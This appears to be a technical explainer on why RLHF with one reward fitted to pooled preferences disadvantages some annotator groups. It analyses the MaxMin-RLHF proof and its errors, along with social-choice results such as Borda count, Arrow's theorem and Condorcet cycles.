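# Souradip Chakraborty's argument that RLHF with a single reward cannot serve diverse groups

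## Training a language model on pooled human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward, a number assigned to each response. Developers learn this reward from people's choices between responses. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued that a model trained on a single reward fitted to everyone's choices together must fall short for some group whose preferences differ from the rest. They derived a lower bound on the shortfall that rises with the difference in preferences.

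The argument concerns RLHF, a late stage of training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it facts and fluent prose, but many of its responses are still unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. RLHF became a standard way to address these problems. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit it with a central part in landmark models such as InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

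### The three steps of RLHF

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. The resulting model, called the reference policy and written π_ref, follows instructions in roughly the right format and tone and is the starting point for all later steps. Liu and colleagues explain that developers train the model further because good written responses are expensive and a fixed set of them cannot keep up with new demands. A more serious problem is that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness seldom come down to one correct response. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write the ideal one.

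The second step, reward modelling, exploits this. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the output of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. The training data contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but in the standard set-up it contains nothing that identifies the annotator.

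From a large number of such records, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. In practice they often take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a small component that outputs one score. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

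P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt x prefers response A to response B. The reward of A for that prompt is r(x, A), exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's reward is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is three units higher, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula.

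In the formula, only differences between rewards affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every response's reward changes nothing. The size of a difference reflects how often people choose A over B. Comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to them. If 95% of annotators slightly prefer A, the fitted difference is three units in A's favour. If 60% choose A and the other 40% find A offensive, the difference is 0.4 in A's favour.

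For simplicity, theorists often assume, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the language model computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in the open model LLaMA 7B). Fitting the reward is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and one list of weights describes everything the reward model has learned about what people want.

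In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The algorithm is commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. Its target is the objective

F_r(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy under training, x is a prompt and y is a response that π gives to it. E stands for the average over prompts and responses, so the first term is the average reward. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities are from those of the reference policy; it is zero only when the two are equal. The positive number β sets the weight of this penalty, and a larger β allows less change. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement.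 Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, training can push the policy far from its starting point and into responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

If nothing else constrains the policy, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In words, the best policy π* takes the probability that the reference policy gave a response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that π_ref gave A and B equally often and that A's reward is one unit higher. With β = 1 the trained model gives A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1 it gives A about 22,000 times as often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, draw attention to this amplification: an error in combining people's judgements that looks minor in the reward model can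 become large in the policy. (Their β is the inverse of the one used above, so in their formulas a larger β allows more change.)

### Disagreement as noise

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for disagreement, since it gives B some chance of being chosen even when A has the higher reward. Under the standard interpretation, there is one true reward, every annotator has roughly the same access to it, and a choice of B is a mistake or a momentary fluctuation in judgment. Halpern and colleagues describe annotators under this view as "interchangeable", meaning that any of them could replace any other, and more data from anyone brings the estimate closer to the truth.

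This is quite reasonable for the question about South Africa's president. An annotator who picked "Jacob Zuma" made a mistake, and mistakes should be averaged out. Halpern and colleagues grant that reward modelling has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But annotators also compare responses to requests for advice on a divorce or for jokes about religion, and one person can prefer blunt advice while another prefers gentle advice without either being mistaken.

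Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the main shortcoming of existing methods is the assumption that human preferences come from a single latent (not directly observed) reward. They cite earlier work on crowdsourced judgements by Aroyo and Welty, who called the idea of one true answer a myth, and later studies in which preferences varied with annotators' race, age and gender.

Developers sometimes discard even the limited information about disagreement that the formula would keep. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, so a pair on which annotators split 60 to 40 enters the training data exactly as a unanimous one does. Where the disagreement is real, they argue, fitting a reward becomes a problem of preference aggregation, the combining of conflicting judgements into one collective ranking,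 rather than estimation. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences can lead to one decision, addresses this problem, and the standard fit is closely related to an eighteenth-century voting rule, the Borda count.

### How pooling averages the groups

Chakraborty and colleagues make the aggregation explicit by dividing the annotators into groups. Each group u has its own probability p_u of preferring A to B, and contributes a share w(u) of the comparisons. Since the pooled dataset does not record who chose, the frequency with which A wins in it is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares:

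p(A ≻ B) = Σ_u w(u) · p_u(A ≻ B)

Σ_u means the sum over all groups. The loss that developers minimise when they fit the reward model is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals this average, provided the model is flexible enough to represent it. Fitting one function to the merged data therefore averages the groups without anyone having to decide to do so.

Suppose the larger group supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers A with probability 0.9, while the smaller group supplies 20% and prefers A with probability 0.2. The pooled frequency of preferring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, which matches neither group but is much closer to the larger one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.15 in favour of A. A reward fitted to the smaller group alone would favour B by about 1.39.

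In the third step, if the reference policy gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A roughly 100,000 times for every time it gives B. It does this even though the reward model correctly reflects that B won about a quarter of the comparisons. At β = 1, the same model would give B 24% of the time, exactly its share of wins in the data. The averaging therefore comes from the reward, but β also affects how strongly the model favours the majority's choice.

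If there were instead no groups, and every annotator chose A 76% of the time, the merged records would look the same and would produce the same fitted reward and trained policy. But the policy would suit everyone in this second population about equally, while in the first it gives a fifth of the annotators the response they usually reject. No amount of data that omits the annotators' identities can distinguish the two cases.

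The weight w(u) is a group's share of the comparisons, which need not match its share of the population or of the model's eventual users. A group that supplies few annotators has little weight in the reward, however many users it has. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that a reward model has to generalise from the responses and prompts in the data to new ones, and from a small sample of annotators to a much wider public.

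### The authors and the publication

Souradip Chakraborty, then at the University of Maryland, and Jiahao Qiu of Princeton University share first authorship equally. The other six authors are Hui Yuan and Mengdi Wang of Princeton, Dinesh Manocha and Furong Huang of Maryland, Alec Koppel of JP Morgan's AI research group, and Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida. They released the paper in February 2024 and presented it that July in Vienna at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading peer-reviewed venue in the field. Alongside the negative result, they proposed a remedy called MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a reward for each group and trains one policy to raise the score of the worst-off group.

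Chakraborty has since repeated the argument. In the doctoral thesis proposal, *A Principled Approach to AI Alignment*, Chakraborty (2025) lists fair treatment of people with diverse preferences as one of three core challenges. In the abstract for the thesis defence on 15 April 2026, *Principled Frameworks for AI Alignment*, Chakraborty (2026) calls RLHF with a single utility "fundamentally insufficient to represent diverse and conflicting preferences". Chakraborty was then a fifth-year doctoral student at Maryland, advised by Huang and Manocha.

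### Pooled rewards in current training

Developers can now derive rewards from sources other than people's comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges responses against a written list of principles. In the reinforcement learning phase, according to TDWI's trade explainer *Constitutional AI* (2026), a model generates pairs of responses, a second model picks the one that better fits the principles, and developers train a reward model on those picks. The result is still a single reward, but human annotators don't make the comparisons, so the averaging formula no longer describes that reward. Halpern and colleagues observe that somebody must still combine people's conflicting values into one document, and then use discretion when its principles clash. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards pools no preferences and instead scores a response by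 a check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct.

The laboratories' own documents show that they mix these methods but do not give the proportions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026 and says that it embeds the document's values directly in training, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, describes post-training aimed at behaviour that fits the constitution, but it also lists "preference selection" first among the tasks Anthropic gives crowd workers. Anthropic's researchers wrote in May 2026 that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and the company reported better results from teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, and from training on documents about the constitution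 and stories of admirable AIs. OpenAI is less specific. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes running from the pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean human preferences, written rules, automatic checks or all of them. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's own models, interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and material created by vendors and experienced professionals. Neither this summary nor Anthropic's account of its crowd work gives a figure for preference comparisons. The 2024 argument therefore applies directly to the part of current training that fits a single reward to many people's choices, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's behaviour that part determines.

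## Chakraborty's proof, its correction and its limits

The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues has two steps. Lemma 1 gives a minimum distance between the pooled reward and one group's own reward. Theorem 1 converts that distance into a minimum alignment gap, the amount by which the pooled policy scores worse on the group's objective than a policy trained for that group alone. They assume unlimited data and a policy that maximises the training objective exactly. The first version of the lemma was false, and the current version of the theorem is still false as printed. The central claim still holds, because a much shorter argument shows that at least one group must have a positive alignment gap.

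### From preferences to rewards

The proof measures the diversity of two groups by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the groups assign to each outcome. A choice between A and B has only two outcomes, so the diversity of groups i and j is |p_i − p_j|, where p_i is the probability that group i prefers A. If one group prefers A with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their diversity is 0.8.

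Call the reward's feature weights φ* when developers fit them to the pooled data and φ_u* when they fit them to group u alone. Because the pooled fit averages the groups by their shares of the comparisons, φ* will usually differ from φ_u*. Lemma 1, in its current form, gives a lower limit on the difference:

‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε(1 − w(u)) / (4D)

The left-hand side is the length of the vector φ* − φ_u*, w(u) is the group's share, and D is an upper limit on the length of any response's feature vector.

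The proof begins with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which changing the weights by a distance δ changes a predicted probability by at most 4Dδ. So if the pooled model's prediction differs from group u's by t, their weights must differ by at least t/(4D).

It remains to find how far the pooled prediction lies from group u's. Take some other group j as a reference point. By the triangle inequality, the distance from u to the pool is at least the distance from u to j minus the distance from j to the pool. The pool is an average of the groups, so its distance from j is at most the weighted average of all the groups' distances from j. Replacing the distance of every group other than u by the largest of them gives a lower limit of (1 − w(u))·ε, where

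ε = Diversity(u, j) − max_{k≠u} Diversity(k, j)

ε is the distance from j to the outlying group, u, minus the distance from j to the next-furthest group. The lemma is informative only when ε is positive. To make ε positive, Chakraborty and colleagues find the two groups that are furthest apart, take whichever of them lies further from any remaining group as u, and use the other as j. They call u the minority, although they don't choose it by its share of the comparisons.

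ε doesn't measure the overall diversity of a population. Suppose three groups prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.15 and 0.1. They are deeply divided, but with the first group as the reference, ε for the third is only 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05.

### From rewards to the policy

Theorem 1 states that the alignment gap for group u satisfies

gap ≥ [λ_ψ / (64β²L_π)] · [ε(1 − w(u)) / D²]

Here β is the penalty weight from the training objective. The constant λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the product of the feature matrix, which has one row for each response, and its transpose. It measures how much a change in the weights must change the rewards. If some change in the weights leaves every reward the same, λ_ψ is zero and the theorem gives no information. L_π is 1/c, where the policies give every response a probability of at least c, so one very improbable response is enough to make the bound small.

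The derivation has four steps:

1. The training objective is strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards around its maximum. A policy's loss is therefore at least a multiple of its squared distance from the best policy.
2. L_π converts the distance between the two policies' probabilities into a distance between the logarithms of those probabilities.
3. The formula for the best policy converts the logarithms into rewards.
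4. λ_ψ converts the rewards into weights, and Lemma 1 supplies the minimum distance between the weights.

### The exact gap in an 80/20 population

There is a shorter route, which gives the gap exactly. It starts from the same formula for the best policy, written here for group u:

π_u*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_u(x, y)/β) / Z_u(x)

where Z_u(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

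r_u(x, y) = β log[π_u*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z_u(x)

Substitute this into the group's training objective. The terms containing π_ref cancel, and for any policy π the objective becomes

F_u(π) = β log Z_u − β·KL(π ‖ π_u*)

with both terms averaged over prompts. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero for the group's own best policy. The alignment gap of the pooled policy is therefore

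gap = β·KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_u*)

Take the earlier population, in which a majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers A with probability 0.9, but let the minority prefer A with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. The pooled probability is then 0.74. If β = 1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, each best policy gives A exactly as often as the people it was trained on prefer it. The pooled policy gives A 74% of the time, the majority's own policy 90% and the minority's own policy 10%. With natural logarithms, the gaps are:

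- minority: 0.74 ln(0.74/0.1) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.9) ≈ 1.481 − 0.323 ≈ 1.16
- majority: 0.74 ln(0.74/0.9) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.1) ≈ −0.145 + 0.248 ≈ 0.10

The gap is measured in units of reward, and the minority's gap is about eleven times the majority's. Before this training, when the model gave A half the time, the gap was 0.51 for both groups. Training on the pooled reward moved the model closer to the majority's best policy and left the minority worse off than with the untrained model.

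At β = 0.1, the pooled policy gives A almost every time. The majority's gap falls to about 0.00003, and the minority's gap rises to about 2.20, the full difference between the minority's rewards for B and A.

The theorem's bound is far below these figures. If a single feature represents the two responses, equal to ½ for A and −½ for B, then D = ½ and λ_ψ = ½. At β = 1 the lowest probability in any of the policies is 0.1, so L_π = 10. With ε = 0.8 and 1 − w(u) = 0.8, the printed theorem puts the minority's gap at 0.002 or more, and the true gap is almost 600 times that bound.

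Some of the slack comes from Lemma 1, which gives a minimum difference in weights of 0.32 when the true difference is 3.24. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which never exceeds ¼. Chakraborty and colleagues change the minus sign to a plus and get a bound of 2 instead. This makes the constant 4D eight times larger than it needs to be. Replacing it with D/2 would raise the lemma's minimum to 2.56.

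### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper had a simpler and stronger lemma. It bounded the mismatch by the group's average diversity from everyone:

‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ (1/2D) · Σ_k w(k) · Diversity(u, k)

This would have meant that the pooled fit got the reward wrong for every group whose preferences differed from another group's, and that the error grew with that group's average disagreement with the others.

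The first version of the lemma fails for three groups of equal size that prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the pooled model fits the middle group exactly and that group's mismatch is zero. The middle group's average diversity is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.27, so with D = ½ the lemma would require a mismatch of at least about 0.27.

In this step, Chakraborty and colleagues mistakenly left the absolute-value signs out of the total variation distance, which sums absolute differences. They treated a group's distance from the average of the groups as equal to its average distance from the groups. The distance from the average can be much smaller, because differences in opposite directions cancel. The average distance is therefore an upper bound on the distance from the average, but the proof needed a lower bound.

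The error carried over to the theorem, whose statement also didn't match its proof. The statement contained the average diversity, with L_π in the numerator. The proof ended with L_π in the denominator and the square of the smallest distance between u and any group. Read literally, that smallest distance is zero, because it includes u's distance from itself.

In the current preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding the bug, and use the lemma with ε. This version handles the three groups correctly. For the group at 0.1, with the group at 0.9 as the reference, ε is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The lemma's argument then implies that the pooled prediction is at least 0.27 away from the group's own, which is consistent with the true distance of 0.4. For the middle group, no choice of reference makes ε positive, so the lemma gives no useful lower bound.

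The new lemma covers only a group that stands out from the rest, whereas the old one would have covered every group that disagreed with another. The paper published at ICML still has the old version, which bounds both the mismatch and the gap by average diversity, and has no acknowledgment of Yang and Zhao. The official proceedings page carries no erratum.

### Errors in the current version

The final step of the corrected theorem contains an algebraic slip. The proof shows that the gap is at least a constant times ‖φ* − φ_u*‖², the squared mismatch. Lemma 1 gives a lower bound on the mismatch itself, so substituting it should produce ε²(1 − w(u))²/(16D²). Chakraborty and colleagues square 4D to get 16D² but leave ε and 1 − w(u) unsquared. Both are at most one, so omitting the squares makes the bound larger than the proof supports.

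This breaks the theorem when groups differ only slightly. Take two groups of equal size that prefer A with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, with β = 1, an even starting model and the same feature of ±½. The pooled policy gives A half the time. By the exact formula, each group's gap is about 0.000002. For the printed bound, ε = 0.002, 1 − w(u) = ½, λ_ψ = ½, D² = ¼ and L_π is almost exactly 2, which gives

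[0.5 / (64 × 2)] × [0.002 × 0.5 / 0.25] ≈ 0.000016

This is about eight times the true gap. The printed bound fails because it shrinks in proportion to the difference between the groups, while the true gap shrinks with the square of that difference. In this set-up it fails whenever the groups lie within about 0.8 percentage points on either side of 50%. With the squares restored, the bound is about 0.000000016, safely below the true gap.

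Two other constants are wrong. Strong concavity gives a loss of at least β/2 times the squared distance between policies, but the proof uses ½ instead of β/2. The denominator should therefore contain β, not β², and at β = 0.1 this error alone makes the bound ten times too large. L_π should also be squared, because it converts a squared distance. With all these corrections, the lower bound on the minority's gap in the 80/20 example would be 0.00013, while the true gap is 1.16.

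The third step of the derivation also omits log Z, the normalising term in the formula for the best policy. Adding five points to every response's reward does not change the best policy, because log Z rises to cancel the addition. Without log Z, the derivation gives a large distance between two identical policies. This is easily fixed by subtracting from each feature its average over the responses to the same prompt, then calculating λ_ψ from the resulting features.

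A more serious problem is that Lemma 1 assumes a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the pooled preferences exactly. This is true for a single pair of responses but generally false for three, even if every group follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose one of two equal groups prefers A to B and A to C with probability 0.9 and is indifferent between B and C. The other prefers A to C and B to C with probability 0.9 and is indifferent between A and B. In the pooled data, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two figures must predict about 84% for the third. The fitted reward is then only the closest available approximation to the average, so the lemma's proof no longer applies as written.

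The theorem also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. An analyst could split the minority in the 80/20 population into two groups, each with 10% of the comparisons and each still preferring A with probability 0.1. The data, the reward, the policy and everyone's gap would stay the same. But the two new groups would be equally far from the majority, so ε for each would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the theorem would no longer guarantee either of them any gap. The rule for choosing u would now select the group that supplies 80% of the comparisons as the "minority", so the theorem would cover that group, whose gap is 0.10, but not the people whose gap is 1.16.

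Even without these errors, the bound would be too weak to show how large the gap is in a real language model. Consider one prompt with n possible responses and a reward with d features. λ_ψ is at most nD²/d, and L_π is at least n because n probabilities that sum to one can't all exceed 1/n. The printed bound therefore can't exceed 1/(64β²d), however sharply the groups disagree. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and β = 1, this limit is about 0.000004.

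### Why some group still falls short

The exact formula avoids all of these problems because it requires only that each group's wishes can be written as a reward and that the group's objective has the usual KL penalty. It does not need linear features, a lower limit on probabilities or the assumption that the pooled preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model.

Since KL divergence is zero only between equal distributions, a group's gap is zero only if the trained policy is that group's best policy. If two groups' best policies differ on some prompt, no single policy can equal both, so at least one group has a positive gap. The best policies differ whenever the groups' Bradley–Terry preferences differ on a pair of responses that the starting model can produce, because the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under each best policy depends on the difference in their rewards.

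This argument also gives a valid bound that rises with disagreement. Let T be the total variation distance between two groups' best policies for a prompt. Any policy must be at least T/2 away from one of them. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. One of the groups therefore has a gap on that prompt of at least

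β · 2(T/2)² = βT²/2

In the 80/20 example, T is 0.8 at β = 1, so under any policy at least one group has a gap of 0.32 or more. Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the result.

The unavoidable loss in this argument comes from having a single policy, however developers obtained it. Developers could still leave a loss if they fit a separate reward for each group but then trained one policy for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF does this, so it can change how the loss is shared between groups but can't eliminate it. Pooling the preferences into one reward also affects how the loss is shared, and in the 80/20 example most of it falls on the smaller group.

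## What social choice theory proves about a single reward

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument needs only two responses, whereas most impossibility results in social choice theory require at least three options. Those results concern the ranking that a vote produces, not how much any group loses from it. Researchers had begun applying them to RLHF before the 2024 paper appeared.

### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

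Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied two classic theorems. Kenneth Arrow's, from 1951, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
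- The collective ranking is transitive: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model by RLHF while treating all annotators equally, and recommends that they publish the rule they use. The claim about equal treatment goes further than the theorem, because many rules count every voter equally but break one of Arrow's other conditions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson from the decades of work since Arrow, which is to weaken independence and choose among the many rules this allows.

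Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of even two people. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides about their own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. Mishra infers that a democratically trained model cannot respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should align models with narrower groups. But the conflict arises only because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. A developer can avoid the conflict by letting users decide their own private matters and ignoring what others want for them, though this sometimes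 overrides a unanimous wish.

Neither theorem involves a trained policy or measures anyone's loss. With two options, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but the minority in the 80/20 example still has an alignment gap of 1.16.

### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

Arrow's theorem does not identify which condition RLHF breaks, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule the standard way of fitting a reward model implements. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is, "hidden context". They assume unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs from a finite list of responses, and a reward model that can assign any number to each response. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, the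 average probability that a response beats another one.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in the reward of any response A must leave the loss unchanged. Differentiating the loss gives, for every A,

Σ_B σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ_B p(A ≻ B)

where both sums run over the other responses. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Adding ½ to both sides, for A's tie with itself, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of the reward for every response. A response with more wins must then have a higher reward.

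Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its score is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its score is 0.7. C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, so its score is 0.2. B has the highest score, although most annotators rank A first. Solving the equation above gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the data it does so only 40%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that produces all three equally often, the trained policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

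So a pooled reward does not always favor the majority. Here it favors a compromise that nobody ranks last, and the larger group is the one that misses its first choice. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this tendency rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward. The order of A and B therefore depends on a third response, which breaks the independence condition. C could even be a clumsier wording of B, since every annotator ranks it directly below B. Voting theorists call such options clones, and language models produce them easily. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies. The proposed repair gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody must decide how to measure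 similarity. Many developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. This changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories and would make A the winner in this example.

Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the scores would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is a well-known feature of Borda count.

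Unlike Chakraborty and colleagues' bound, their result identifies the winner but not the size of anyone's loss. They use a hypothetical example to show how the loss can fall on a minority. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money. With only two options, Borda count and majority voting pick the same winner.

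### How RLHF differs from an election

Conitzer and colleagues' paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They argue that developers should choose an aggregation method deliberately, but they prove no new theorem. In one of their examples, with 23 voters and three options, three respected voting rules produce three different winners. They divide the choice into who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how developers combine it.

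They suggest choosing who gives feedback by borrowing from the methods that select representative citizens' assemblies. Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Free-text comments meet only the first two requirements. To combine feedback, they propose that a jury rank each set of responses and that an openly chosen rule merge the rankings. Alternatively, a model could predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and a rule could combine the predictions for a representative sample. The rule also affects people's incentive to rate honestly. If three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. On this view, MaxMin-RLHF, which judges a policy by its worst-off group, is one of many possible rules.

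Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious about the analogy. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible prompts and responses are endless, each annotator sees a few pairs, and the annotators may not represent the users. Developers also need a function that can score responses nobody has seen, rather than a single winner. Some conditions from voting theory therefore need rewriting, and others, such as a ban on ties, become unnecessary. Dai and Fleisig also think lying by annotators is a less pressing problem when there are so many responses, and cite work on simpler classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome much.

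They warn against concluding from results such as Arrow's that a democracy that relies on direct public input is untenable, which they call a "naive interpretation". They argue that the conditions that matter depend on the decision. This is a fair objection to Mishra's broader conclusions, but it doesn't affect the argument from KL divergence, which needs no voting axioms.

### Overturning a unanimous preference

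Because a reward model must score unseen responses, it can fail in a way that elections don't. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward fitted as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank response B above response A even though every annotator prefers A. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume rewards of this form.

A version of their construction uses two features. Two-thirds of annotators prefer the response whose features have the higher sum, and the remaining third prefer the one with less of the first feature. Let A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). The larger group ranks them A, B, C and the smaller group C, B, A. The best fit spaces the rewards 0.47 apart. Since A and B differ only in the first feature, its weight must be 0.47. B exceeds C by one unit of each feature, and the first feature already accounts for the whole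 difference in reward, so the second gets no weight.

Now consider C′ = (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers it to C because its features have a higher sum and its first feature is lower. But the fitted reward counts only the first feature, so it ranks C′ below C. Adding C′ to the training data, along with similar near-copies of A and B, doesn't correct the order. C and C′ are so close that changing the weights would improve the fit on this pair very little and worsen the fit on the disputed pairs by more.

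Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, including the standard one, and holds even if developers know every annotator's complete ranking. It shows that the reward can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, so the failure is not specific to minorities. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that never reverses a unanimous preference. It ranks responses by their pairwise wins, as far as a linear reward allows.

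The problem disappears if the reward model can score each response separately, because Borda count respects unanimity. How much the problem matters in practice therefore depends on how flexible reward models are. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that it persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They also found that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction of feature space and by the same distance. Reward models built on language models are far larger than these networks, and neither paper measures how often they overturn a unanimous preference.

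### Cycles that no reward can represent

If three groups of equal size rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same majorities in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no single reward fits them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each two-thirds majority requires a reward difference of ln 2. The three differences should therefore add up to 3 ln 2 around the cycle, but for any reward they add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

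This is a more serious failure than the inexact fit in the previous section's three-response example, where a reward could still rank the responses in the order that majorities prefer. With a cycle, no such order exists.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, under a general model of random preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The practical effect on reward models may be small, though, because a single cycle anywhere among the responses counts, even one involving three answers that the language model would almost never give.

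Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring the error from using a single reward. They split a reward model's excess error into a part caused by features too coarse to tell responses apart and a part caused by preferences that no reward can reconcile. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal preference cycles that coarser features hide. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

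### Average welfare and Nash learning

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* whether RLHF at least serves users well on average, setting aside how it treats minorities. In their model, each user gives each response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(s·(u(A) − u(B))). A larger s means that choices follow utilities more reliably. (The paper writes s as β, but this is not the β of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

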